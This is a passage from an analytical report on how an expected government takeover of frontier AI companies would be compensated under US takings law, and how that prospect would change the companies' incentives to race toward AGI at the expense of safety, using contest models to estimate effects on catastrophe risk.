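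For an AI company, it would be hard to separate commercial demand from the government's emergency demand. The owners can claim the added value if banks and drug companies are paying more for its models, but probably not if the price has risen because the Pentagon is desperate for AGI. In the earlier example, money accounts for 60 of the prize's 100 points. If 15 of those 60 come from the government's emergency demand, a court would award 45, and c would be 0.45 instead of 0.6.

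The same rules make it hard to profit from a buyout. If Congress approved The Project in 2027 and the government took the companies in 2028, a court could deduct any rise in their share prices that came from the expected purchase. It would have less reason to deduct a rise that came from better models. A company would therefore gain little by racing just to be bought out, unless the government chose to pay more than the law requires.

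A government can also reduce what it must pay by capping prices before it takes anything. The US government capped the prices of many goods during the Second World War, and the Supreme Court let it pay only the capped price for cured pork and black pepper it had taken, although replacing the pork would have cost more. Price controls on AI services might similarly reduce what a government pays in compulsory purchases.

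### Does the share price already include AGI?

Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so a court valuing the company could start from a daily price. Investors who think Anthropic may build AGI will already have paid something for that chance. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds*, market value normally reflects all of a property's available economic uses, but courts exclude merely possible or imaginary uses and the owner's "speculative schemes." A government lawyer would surely argue that profits from an unbuilt AGI are speculative. The owners could answer that investors were paying real money for the chance of those profits.

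A company's share price can include a chance of AGI and still be far below the value of having it. Suppose investors think four companies are equally likely to win a prize worth 100, so each company's share price includes 25 for it. One company succeeds in secret, and the government takes it over before the news gets out. If a court bases compensation on the last share price, the owners receive full market value but get only 25 for something worth 100. They could argue that an informed buyer would have paid more, but the government may well have classified the evidence they need to prove it. If the company announces its success first, the price should jump before the takeover. An expected takeover therefore gives shareholders a reason to want an early announcement and the company's security staff a reason to resist one.

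Fear of a takeover can also lower the price on which the payment is based. Suppose a company's shares would be worth W if nobody feared a takeover, investors put the chance of one at q, and courts award a fraction k of the last share price, P. Then:

**P = (1 − q)W + qkP, so P = (1 − q)W / (1 − qk)**

If courts pay the full share price, k is 1 and P equals W, so owners lose nothing from the fear of a takeover. If q is 40 percent and k is 0.8, the price falls to about 0.88W and the payment to about 0.71W. Owners then lose 29 percent of W in a takeover, although the court withholds only 20 percent of the share price. Judges could correct for this by ignoring a fall caused by the threat of seizure, just as they ignored the rise in Miller. But it would be hard to tell how much of a fall in an AI company's shares came from that threat.

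### Taking the technology and leaving the company

The government may want a company's technology more than its shares. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498 (*Patent and copyright cases*), it can already use any patented invention without permission, and the owner's remedy is to sue for "reasonable and entire compensation." In *Who's Afraid of Section 1498?*, Morten and Duan (2020) found that this power was widely accepted in both world wars. They recommend it for emergencies because the government can act quickly, use only what it needs, and let an impartial court settle the payment after the crisis.

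An AI company has few patents that matter this much. Model weights come from a mathematical training process, so they lack the human author that copyright requires, and many advances in AI are too abstract or too hard to define for a patent. Musser explains that companies rely mainly on trade secrets. In a 1984 case about the pesticide maker Monsanto, the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets are private property under the Fifth Amendment. The government had required companies to submit confidential data, and it owed them compensation if it promised to keep that data secret and then used it to approve competitors' products.

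A forced merger would do something similar on a much larger scale by making each company's methods available to its former rivals. The leading company would lose the most and would have a reasonable claim to compensation. That claim would be weaker if the government had never promised secrecy, and could disappear if the company signed its rights away. Aschenbrenner's "voluntary" merger might leave the owners worse off than an open seizure, because they would receive only what they had negotiated.

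### Losses that bring no payment

Compensation law protects owners best when the government physically takes something from them. The Supreme Court has required payment when a cable box took up about one and a half cubic feet of a building, and when growers had to hand over raisins under a government marketing program. It has been much less generous to owners who keep their property but are barred from using it as they planned.

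In the leading case, decided in 1978, New York City had refused to let the Penn Central company build a 53-story office tower on top of Grand Central Terminal. The Supreme Court found no taking, partly because Penn Central could still earn a reasonable return from the station. Judges in such cases look at how much value the owner has lost and kept, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of action the government took. Payment is automatic only when a rule removes every economically beneficial use of the property, and it is unclear whether that exception extends beyond land.

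An AI company would find this test hard to pass. Anthropic kept selling its other models during the ban of June 2026, so it would probably have had a weak claim for the lost revenue. Even a year-long ban might not count as a taking if the company had other profitable products. In a close race, a ban that long could deprive the leader of most of the prize.

A company that rents its computers also risks losing access to them without compensation. In a 1923 case, a customer with a contract for some of a steelmaker's output got no compensation after the government requisitioned all of it. If the government used the Defense Production Act to reserve a cloud provider's chips, an AI company that had rented them might be in the same position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

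These differences give a government on a tight budget a reason to avoid outright seizure. Senator Sanders' bill of June 2026 would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, as Fortune reported. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that the government would still have to pay for the shares, even if the transfer is called a tax. The post is hostile to the plan, but its legal argument seems strong because the bill aims partly to give the government control. It also concedes that stakes won through subsidies or regulatory pressure, as with Intel, are less obviously unconstitutional. OpenAI has reportedly offered a stake voluntarily. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* describes OpenAI's proposal to donate 5 percent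 of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion, to a public wealth fund.

### Seizing only the shares that carry control

The cheapest way to seize a company may leave nearly all its shares with their current owners. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) uses the example of a company with 100 million shares at $2 each. The government could buy the whole company for $200 million, or gain control by taking 51 percent of the shares for $102 million. If a few special shares carried most of the votes, the government would need to take only those to gain control.

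Anthropic has such shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of common stock in the company's filing, only one of them for sale. The Long-Term Benefit Trust controls the single Class T share, which carries the right to appoint a majority of the board. A company owned by the founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the voting power. Neither share has any claim to Anthropic's profits or assets. Whoever held both would control a company that was seeking a stock market value of $1.4 trillion when Porcaro wrote.

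Porcaro thinks a court would set a price above zero for the two shares, because control of Anthropic is worth something, but that the price might be far below $1.4 trillion. Ordinary shareholders might have a weak case for compensation of their own, because they bought their shares knowing that others would control the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put its stated purpose ahead of profit, and it has warned investors that the trust may act against their financial interests.

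Some of the case law supports Porcaro's argument. In 2003, the Supreme Court considered a program that used the interest on small deposits that lawyers held for clients. The deposits could not have earned the clients any net interest, so the Court held that even if this was a taking, the clients had lost no money and the government owed them nothing. A government lawyer could make the same argument about a share with no claim to profit. When the government takes part of someone's land, it must also pay for any damage to the rest. This rule may not help the ordinary shareholders, because the two special shares have different owners. But market value depends on what a buyer would pay, and many buyers would pay billions of dollars for control of Anthropic. If the shares can't be sold, a court would have to value them some other way.

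Porcaro admits several weaknesses. The approach is novel, and a court might view it with skepticism. Shareholders would sue, engineers might leave, and nobody can be sure how a court would set compensation. A president acting alone would also face the objection that defeated Truman. Porcaro thinks such a seizure may be unlikely anytime soon.

The word "discount" is also a little misleading, because the government would be buying less. Ordinary shareholders would still own their claim to Anthropic's profits, and they might lose little if the government ran the company much as before. If it turned Anthropic into a weapons laboratory and stopped selling to the public, they could lose most of their investment and would have to persuade a court that this loss was also a taking. The founders would lose control in either case, so the people who decide how fast Anthropic works would have more to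 fear from this kind of takeover than the company's investors would.

Other companies have similar structures. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta's stock but has 61 percent of the votes. OpenAI's nonprofit parent holds 26 percent of the company and appoints its whole board.

### What companies gained from earlier national projects

The American railroads came closest to a well-paid takeover. President Wilson took control of them in December 1917, using a power Congress had granted the year before. The owners kept their property, while a new federal agency ran the trains and set wages and rates. A law of March 1918 guaranteed each company a yearly payment equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917, which had been good years for the industry. The government returned the railroads in March 1920, after losing more than a billion dollars. The companies then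 faced tighter regulation, including a rule that they hand over half of any earnings above 6 percent of the value of their property.

For a mature industry, this was close to full compensation. The same formula would be much less generous to a company that had just built AGI, because the payment would be based on its average income from years when it had only weaker models. Two years of government control would also give its rivals time to catch up, which was less of a risk for a railroad with its own tracks.

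DuPont designed, built and ran the Manhattan Project's plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and it gave up any patents from the work. Critics had accused the chemical company of profiteering in the First World War, and it wanted to avoid a repeat. The government owned the plant, and DuPont handed its operation to General Electric in 1946. In 1950 DuPont agreed to build and run another nuclear plant for the government, again for a one-dollar fee, but its private business remained in chemicals.

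DuPont could afford this because it earned its money elsewhere. Google could perhaps take a similar role and rely on its search business for income, but Anthropic and OpenAI have no other large business. DuPont's example also shows that part of R can be reputation, which a company may value even when the fee is trivial.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was harsher toward private business. It gave a new federal commission ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb) and of nearly all the plants that made it. It also abolished patents on inventions useful only for making this material or atomic weapons. Inventors could apply to the commission for compensation. Enrico Fermi and his Italian colleagues had patented a way of making radioactive materials with slow neutrons, and the method became important for producing plutonium. They did not reach a settlement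 until 1953, when they received about $300,000. A 1954 law let private companies own reactors under license, and a commercial nuclear power industry followed.

The act is a discouraging precedent for a company that hopes to build AGI first and keep it. Private business returned only after eight years, and the companies that later sold reactors were not necessarily those that had done the wartime work. The government paid inventors for particular patents, but not for the industry they might have built.

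In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner prefers the example of Boeing, which built the B-29, B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707, the airliner that ushered in the jet age. He expects the companies in The Project to move on to private civilian uses of superintelligence in the same way once "the initial peril" has passed. Boeing made money on its military contracts, kept its independence and put about $16 million of its own into the prototype that led to the 707. But the government also had other manufacturers build the B-29, so Boeing's position wasn't exclusive.

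Boeing is an imperfect precedent for a takeover because it was never taken over. The government could also forbid Boeing to sell bombers abroad while still letting airlines buy the 707. With AI, the same model can write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in an enemy's networks, so a government that feared the military use might restrict the commercial one for a long time.

Delay reduces the value of what the leading company keeps. If a company expects civilian rights worth 30 after five years and discounts future gains by 20 percent a year, those rights are worth about 12 today. They could be worth even less if every company in the merger received the same rights, because the winner would have no advantage over the others.

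The role may also reward people other than the owners. Aschenbrenner tells researchers that if they come through it, working on The Project will be "the most important thing we ever did." A researcher who believes this might welcome a takeover, even with closer monitoring and less freedom to leave, but shareholders would get nothing from this kind of reward.

### Rough values for c and R

The values below are judgments based on these laws and precedents. They again assume a prize of 100, with 60 for money and 40 for control, so c can't rise above 0.6 in most of these takeovers. The passive stake is included for comparison, although it isn't a takeover.

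| Form | c, low to high | R, low to high | Main reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated passive stake of 5 percent | 0.97 | 0 to 5 | How much goodwill the gift buys |
| Control over release | 0.4 to 0.95 | 0 | Whether a ban lasts weeks or long enough for rivals to catch up |
| Compelled supply | 0.6 to 0.85 | 0 to 5 | The price, and what the state does with the model |
| Temporary operation, as with the railroads | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0 to 10 | Whether payment reflects AGI or earlier income |
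| Seizure of controlling shares only | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0 to 10 | Whether the state keeps running the company for profit |
| Half the stock taken as a tax | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0 to 5 | Whether courts order payment |
| Forced merger into a national project | 0.1 to 0.6 | 5 to 30 | The terms of the merger, and when civilian business resumes |
| Full state ownership | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0 to 15 | Whether the share price reflects AGI when the state takes over |

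Even the best merger in the table leaves the company 10 short of the prize, since it returns 60 and adds a role worth 30. But for an investor who cares only about money, full payment in the same merger would make c equal to 1, and any share in the profits from the company's new role would be a gain.

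## Does a smaller expected prize slow the race?

Economists study races like this with contest models, in which several parties spend money to improve their chances of winning a prize that only one can have. In the simplest model, companies that expect to lose part of the prize spend less because they have less to gain from winning. But that model leaves out the danger that hurrying could cause a catastrophe. In some models that include this danger, a state could take half of everything the companies own without slowing them at all.

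### Spending in a simple contest

Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, traces the standard model to the economist Gordon Tullock. Each company's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent, and no company gets its money back, whether it wins or loses. Suppose N equal companies compete for a prize V. If one of them spends x while all of them together spend S, that company expects to gain:

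**(x / S)V − x**

One more dollar raises its chance of winning by (S − x)/S². The company should keep spending until this extra chance, multiplied by V, is worth only a dollar. Equal companies end up spending the same amount, so S is Nx and the condition becomes (N − 1)V/(N²x) = 1. Solving for x gives:

**spending per company = (N − 1)V / N²**

With three companies, each spends two-ninths of the prize. If the prize, V, is $900 billion, each spends $200 billion. A one-in-three chance of winning $900 billion is worth $300 billion, so each company's expected profit is $100 billion.

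Now suppose the companies put the chance of a takeover, q, at 40 percent. They expect the state to pay a quarter of the prize in compensation and to offer no valuable role, so c is 0.25 and R is zero. The expected prize is then 0.6 × 900 + 0.4 × 225 = $630 billion, which is 30 percent less than $900 billion, and each company's spending also falls by 30 percent, from $200 billion to $140 billion.

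A valuable role in the state's project can cancel this effect. If R equals the uncompensated part of the prize, (1 − c)V, which is $675 billion here, the expected prize returns to $900 billion and spending to $200 billion. But the most generous estimate of R in the previous section was 30 percent of the prize, or $270 billion, which would bring spending back only to $164 billion.

A smaller prize fairly reliably reduces effort. Corchón proves that in a broad class of contests between equal rivals, a larger prize leads to more effort. The size of the effect depends on how quickly costs rise with effort. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) shows that in one contest where costs grow with the square of effort, spending grows with the square of the prize, so a 30 percent smaller prize would cut spending by about half. If costs rise in the same way in Tullock's model, the same cut in the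 prize reduces spending by 30 percent but effort by only about 16 percent, because the companies first give up their most expensive work.

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, recommended taxing AI and using public procurement, partly to reduce what competitors could expect to gain. An expected government takeover resembles such a tax, but companies have to estimate how much it would reduce their gains.

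### The gap between winning and losing

A company decides how hard to compete by comparing what it gets if it wins with what it gets if it loses. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) applies this to contests with several rounds, where a player's effort in each round depends on how much more winning that round is worth than losing it. The effect of an expected takeover therefore also depends on what happens to the losers.

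Suppose each of the three companies also has an existing business worth $300 billion, which it keeps if it loses. The winner then has $1,200 billion and each loser $300 billion, so the gap is still $900 billion. If the state takes over all three and pays each a quarter of its value, the winner gets $300 billion and each loser $75 billion, a gap of $225 billion. With a 40 percent chance of such a takeover, each company spends $140 billion, as before. If the state instead takes over only the winner on the same terms, the winner gets $300 billion, the same amount each loser keeps. Winning then brings no gain if a takeover follows, and each company spends only $120 billion.

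The same reasoning applies to R. A role worth $675 billion restores the full race only if the winner alone gets it. If the state gives all three companies an equally good role in a merged project, winning doesn't affect how good a company's role is, so spending stays at $140 billion. However, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* points out that teams could still race one another inside a single project. If the companies expect the leading team to run that project, they have a reason to compete for the lead before it starts.

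### Trading safety for speed

In Tullock's model, companies can improve their chance of winning only by spending money. AI companies might also improve theirs by cutting safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents one of the first models of this choice. Each of n teams has an ability drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

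A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, a rival's working AI is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity," but it is simply the gap between winning and losing. In one version, the teams know nobody's ability, including their own. A team that gives up a little safety becomes slightly more likely to win, and slightly more likely to cause a disaster if it does. These two effects balance when:

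**s = µ / (en)**

The teams take no risks if µ, the importance of capability relative to safety, is greater than the number of teams multiplied by e, which measures how bad it is for a team to lose to a rival. With three teams, µ equal to 1 and e equal to 0.5, each team chooses a safety level of two-thirds, and the chance of disaster is one-third. If e is 1, so that losing is as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster rises to two-thirds.

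Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss seizure, but their model shows how it could either stop teams from taking risks or have no effect, depending on what losing is worth. Suppose winning is worth 1, and the state takes 30 percent of the winner's reward but nothing from the losers. If losing is worth 0.5, the gap between winning and losing falls from half of the winner's reward to two-sevenths of it (0.2 out of 0.7), and the teams stop taking risks. If losing is worth nothing, the gap is still the winner's whole reward. The teams then have 30 percent less to gain by winning but also 30 percent less to lose in a disaster, so they behave exactly as before.

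### Gan's racing hurdle

Gan (2026) quantified this trade-off for three AI companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for developing stronger models. A company that uses more finishes sooner, but it knows less about how to make AI safe when it reaches each new level of capability. A catastrophic AI failure or a loss of control over AI destroys the value of all three companies, whichever one causes it.

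Each company therefore has to decide whether another month of delay is worthwhile. Waiting can make a catastrophe less likely, but it also postpones the company's reward and gives its rivals a better chance of winning. Gan calculates how much risk a month of delay must remove before a racing company will accept it:

**racing hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π**

N is the number of companies. The monthly discount rate, r, is how much less a company values a reward that comes a month later. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a head start helps. Each month ahead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ, where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain is π, which equals Π/(Π + NB). Here Π is the prize and B, the common stake, is the value that each company keeps whether it wins or loses, as long as there is no catastrophe.

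In Gan's baseline, N is 3, r is 0.25 percent a month, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. With these values, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5, and the hurdle is about 8.3 percent (0.75 plus 7.5). The hurdle is measured in cumulative hazard, which is risk added up over time and isn't quite the same as a probability. For example, a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

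Gan gives no dollar values, but a prize of $900 billion and a common stake of $300 billion per company fit the baseline. If all three companies are level, each can expect $300 billion plus a third of the prize, or $600 billion. Finishing a month earlier raises a company's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth $15 billion, or 2.5 percent of what it expects. Getting the money sooner adds another 0.25 percent. A company that slows down alone gives up this 2.75 percent but reduces only the third of the danger that comes from its own models. It therefore will not wait unless a month's delay by the whole industry would remove at least three times as much risk, or 8.25 percent.

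With this hurdle, the companies put 50 percent of their computing power into research, finish in 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a rule set the same research share for all of them, their total value would be highest at a share of only 0.06 percent. They would then take 69 months to finish, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent. Gan also considers choosing the winner by lottery, so that speed doesn't matter. The research share would then be 0.33 percent and the chance of catastrophe 12 percent.

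Competition for the prize therefore causes most of the harm in the baseline, partly because each company ignores the danger it creates for the others. If the companies still competed but fully accounted for the danger from their own research, research would fall to 3.1 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 33 percent.

### Taking the prize or taking everything

The prize drives the race in Gan's model, so one might expect the companies to slow down if a state took the prize away. Gan doesn't model a takeover, but the formula can be extended to cover one by changing the prize, the common stake or both. The calculations below use the dollar values above and treat a 50 percent chance of losing everything as equivalent to losing half for certain. The research shares come from cases that Gan worked out for other purposes, with the same or similar hurdles.

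| What owners expect to lose | Prize ($ billion) | Common stake per company ($ billion) | π | Hurdle | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | 300 | 0.50 | 8.25% | 50% |
| 30 percent of the prize | 630 | 300 | 0.41 | 6.9% | Just over 25% |
| Half of the prize | 450 | 300 | 0.33 | 5.75% | 11% to 25% |
| Half of everything | 450 | 150 | 0.50 | 8.25% | 50% |
| Half of the common stake | 900 | 150 | 0.67 | 10.75% | 95%, the maximum |

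An expected takeover slows the race if it would take only the prize, by covering only the most advanced models and leaving the companies' ordinary business alone. In the earlier example, the expected prize fell by 30 percent, which would cut the research share roughly in half. This would delay the finish only from 18 months to about 22, because the companies' computing power would keep growing, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 66 percent. If owners expected to lose half the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall to between 53 and 66 percent.

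If the state takes the same fraction of everything, the hurdle doesn't change. If it takes half, for example, the companies have half as much to gain by winning and half as much to lose in a catastrophe. Senator Sanders' proposed 50 percent tax on AI companies' stock comes close to this case, since the state would own half of their present business and half of any future profits from AGI.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) offers some support for this result from a different model, in which two companies can change their speed at any time and a disaster permanently ends the profits of both. If the state took a constant share of both companies' profits, the value of every choice would fall in the same proportion, so each company would choose as before. A share that grew with a company's capability would make it easier for the companies to sustain a slower pace, because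 profits after the state's share would rise less steeply with capability.

Taking half of the common stake makes the race worse. The companies have less to lose in a catastrophe while the prize stays the same, so they put as much computing power as possible into research. They finish in 14.6 months, with an 81 percent chance of catastrophe. A government could produce this result by accident if it restricted sales of existing models but promised a lucrative national contract to the first company to reach AGI.

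These results seem to contradict Tullock's model, in which halving the prize halves the spending. In Tullock's model, the owners bear the full cost of competing and the state takes part of the reward. In Gan's model, a company that hurries risks losing its future value, and a proportional takeover reduces that value too. Real companies both spend money and take this risk. But even in Tullock's model, a state that took half the shares at the start would also bear half of the later spending, so the present owners would have no reason to cut it. A takeover therefore reduces spending more reliably if the owners expect it after they have paid for the race.

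Owners also have things to lose that the state can't take, such as their own lives. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would find it easier to slow down if they took losses to society into account. Suppose each company in Gan's model values avoiding a catastrophe at $300 billion more than its financial stake. If the state takes half of the prize and half of the financial stake, the company's hurdle falls from 5.75 percent to 4.5 percent, because the extra $300 billion is unaffected. A proportional takeover would therefore slow these companies slightly.

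### How far to trust the numbers

Gan presents the baseline as an illustration. The 18-month takeoff period and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the companies would put 50 percent of their computing power into research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the hurdle starts at only about 1.7 percent, and taking half the prize still lowers it, to about 1.4 percent. Competition for the prize is then a smaller part of the problem.

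Gan's method also can't separate κ from π, since many combinations of the two would produce the same race. The effect of a takeover depends heavily on which combination is right. If π were 0.8 and κ correspondingly lower, taking half the prize would reduce the hurdle only from 8.25 to 7 percent. When winning accounts for nearly all of a company's value, taking the prize is almost the same as taking all of that value. An expected takeover might therefore do less to slow a company that depends entirely on AI than one like Google, which has a large business to protect.

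Gan's model also leaves out revenue before the finish. Companies sell each new AI system as they develop it, and a takeover of AGI might come too late to affect those sales. Naudé and Dimitri found that an "intermediate prize" of this kind raises investment in research. A company that expected the state to take AGI could therefore still have a commercial reason to keep improving its systems until then. Gan also fixes each company's research share for the whole period, so the companies can't respond to new signs that a takeover is coming. The model also can't show what happens if they expect a takeover before the finish.

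### Companies that race for control or a mission

Some people in the race want more than money. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) contrasts the companies' public commitments to benefit humanity with their incentive to beat competitors and gain market share.

If control again accounts for 40 percent of the $900 billion prize, a founder who values control loses $360 billion in a takeover, even when the state pays the full market price for the winner's shares. With a 40 percent chance of takeover, the founder values winning at $756 billion and would spend $168 billion on it instead of $200 billion. The prospect of a takeover would therefore make this founder less eager to race even if the buyout were generous, unless the state also offered a position with real influence over AGI.

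A founder may also race to keep AGI out of a rival's hands. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this founder has high enmity (e). If the founder expects the state to take over whichever company wins, and trusts the state, it matters less who gets there first, because the rival would not be free to misuse AGI. But a founder who thought the rival's methods were dangerous would still have a strong reason to finish first, because the state would take over a model that the rival had designed and trained, and would probably keep many of the rival's staff.

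Some rewards would survive any takeover. Whoever built AGI first would keep the distinction of having done so. Another motive for building AGI, which Naudé and Dimitri mention, is an "essentially religious" belief in technology as the savior of humanity. A person with this belief might be content for the state to own AGI as long as it arrived soon.

Experiments suggest that people compete for reasons other than the prize. *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2014) discusses participants who bid for a prize worth nothing, and a correlation between those bids and bids for more valuable prizes. The survey leaves open whether these people enjoy winning or are making mistakes.

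In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the faster, unsafe option even when it carried the highest risk to themselves. They were more likely to do so when they were behind. A smaller prize might not remove this urge to catch up, though the versions of the experiment varied the risk rather than the prize.

A smaller prize could make cooperation harder. Dechenaux and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which participants could cooperate in a patent race. They often did, mostly when they started level, but when the prize was small, cooperation typically broke down as they approached the finish. A laboratory game can't support firm conclusions about AI companies, but this result is a reason to doubt that an expected takeover would lead them to agree on a slower pace.

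### Investors who can leave

Founders with a mission still need money, and investors can put theirs into other industries. They have a reason to do so if expropriation risk, the chance that a state takes an investment without full payment, is high in AI. Corchón includes a choice of this kind in the contest model by letting each competitor earn a fixed return, ρ, somewhere else. In Tullock's contest, each of N companies expects to gain V/N² after paying its costs. Companies therefore enter until this gain falls to ρ, which gives:

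**number of companies = √(V / ρ)**

If the prize is $900 billion and investors can earn $100 billion elsewhere, the race can support exactly three companies. If an expected takeover reduces the prize to $630 billion, three companies would gain only $70 billion each, so the backers of one should withdraw. The other two would each spend $157.5 billion, or $315 billion in total. This is just over half of the $600 billion that three companies would have spent on the original prize, and well below the $420 billion they would have spent on the smaller one.

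In one model, when a company withdraws from a three-way race, each of the others spends more than the $140 billion it would otherwise have spent, because it now has a better chance of winning. In Gan's model, the remaining companies slow down instead. Going from three companies to two lowers the hurdle from 8.3 to 5 percent even if the prize stays the same, and research falls from 50 to 11 percent of computing power. The companies take almost 28 months to finish, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 53 percent. Both models predict that losing a competitor would make the race as a whole less intense, but their predictions for each remaining company differ.

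Investors will leave AGI companies only if they have somewhere safer to put their money. If they also expected the state to seize chipmakers, cloud providers and power companies, they would expect lower returns there and have less reason to move. They also can't easily withdraw money that a company has already spent or promised. Anthropic's computing commitments, which Mowshowitz put at roughly $800 billion, may be hard to cancel even if its investors become much more worried about a takeover.

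Bostrom (2025) proposed an "open global investment" model for developing AGI, in which people around the world could own shares in the companies and the risk of expropriation would be lower. This might distribute the benefits of AGI more widely. But in Tullock's contest, a lower risk of expropriation raises the expected prize, which would attract more competitors and lead them to spend more.

Corchón's model assumes that the contest no longer affects a company that leaves it, but a company that quit the AGI race would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that when there are enough competitors, companies keep racing even if they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that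 such companies "may as well participate" and hope to win. Some companies might therefore keep racing even if the prospect of a takeover made AGI a bad investment.

Less money could also make the remaining companies less careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that fewer resources per company always delay the expected arrival of AGI. But when there are only a few competitors, fewer resources also make a catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives, because the companies have less to spend on safety. Frontier AI is concentrated in a few companies, so if investors withdrew, AGI might arrive later but be more dangerous.

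## Can the prospect of a takeover make companies hurry?

So far, this report has assumed that the state takes over only after a company has won the race. If a takeover could come sooner, a company has a reason to finish before the state acts. Companies might also hurry because the state rewards the leader, because a large enough company is hard to seize, or because owners can still move money and technology out of the state's reach. These arguments come mostly from the economics of oil and from fictional scenarios, so applying them to real AI companies takes some inference.

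### Selling the oil before the state comes

The economist Ngo Van Long published the classic version of the argument in 1975, in *Resource Extraction under the Uncertainty about Possible Nationalization*. He considered the owner of an exhaustible resource, such as an oil field, that the government might nationalize at an unknown time. If the owner leaves oil in the ground and hopes for a higher price, the state may take it before it can be sold. Selling the oil now turns it into money that the state can't take with the field. Long found that this owner at first extracts faster than one who feels safe, and runs out sooner unless the state takes the field first.

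A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose extraction costs nothing, the state pays no compensation, the interest rate is r, and the chance of seizure is h per year. Also suppose that demand rises by ε percent when the price falls by 1 percent. The owner then extracts oil at this annual rate:

**share of remaining reserves = ε(r + h)**

If ε is 2 and the interest rate is 4 percent, a safe owner extracts 8 percent of the remaining oil a year. A 10 percent annual risk of seizure raises this to 28 percent. After about six years the threatened owner produces less than the safe one, because so little oil is left. The formula adds the risk of seizure to the interest rate, so the owner behaves as if much more impatient.

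Later economists pointed out that the threat of a takeover also discourages exploration, which costs money at the start and pays off later, when the state may already own the field. A threatened owner empties known fields faster but looks for fewer new ones, so total production could rise or fall.

An AI company can sell its current models harder, like an owner emptying a known oil field. But AGI is more like an undiscovered field, and Long's result gives no reason to look for one. The case for hurrying toward AGI also assumes that the company can bring the discovery forward and will be safer once it has made it.

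### A monthly risk of seizure

Gan's racing hurdle, the amount of danger that a month's delay must remove before a company accepts it, provides a way to work this out. Suppose there is a chance μ each month that the state takes everything from a company that has not yet reached AGI. A company that gets there keeps its reward. Waiting another month now costs the company r + μ instead of r, so the hurdle becomes:

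**racing hurdle = N(r + μ) + κ(N − 1)π**

With three companies and a monthly seizure risk of 1 percent, the hurdle rises from about 8.3 percent to about 11.3 percent (3 × 1.25 plus 7.5). This calculation extends the model and is not one of Gan's own results. The extra 1 percent adds three points because each company counts only a third of the danger its speed creates.

In Gan's baseline, a hurdle of 10.6 percent is enough to make companies put 95 percent of their computing power into research, the most the model allows. A seizure risk of about 0.8 percent a month would therefore lead to the same 14.6-month finish and 81 percent chance of catastrophe as an expected loss of half the common stake. At a seizure risk of 1 percent a month, finishing sooner would lower the companies' chance of a takeover before they finish from about 16 to about 14 percent. They would accept six more points of catastrophe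 risk to avoid about three points of takeover risk.

Compensation weakens the effect. If owners expect the state to pay 60 percent of the company's value, they stand to lose only the other 40 percent in a seizure, and the hurdle rises to about 9.5 percent. Full payment would remove the reason to hurry for an investor who cares only about money, but not for a founder who wants control.

Investors could also respond to the threat of a takeover by providing less money, just as oil companies respond by exploring less. Gan's model leaves this out because it takes the growth of computing power as given. In Tullock's contest, a 16 percent chance of losing the prize would cut spending by 16 percent. But companies that put 95 percent of their computing power into research would have to lose about 47 percent of that power before the time they needed to finish rose back to 18 months. In this combination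 of models, the effect of hurrying outweighs the effect of lost investment unless many investors leave altogether.

A more serious objection is that reaching AGI may not protect a company from takeover. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects the government to act because AGI is close. If he is right, a company that hurries brings the takeover forward and reaches AGI when the government most wants to own it. The deadline argument works better for takeovers that have little to do with a company's progress, such as those that follow an election, a war or public anger about layoffs. Even then, the company needs some reason to think the government would leave it alone after it reached AGI.

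### Competing to be the state's choice

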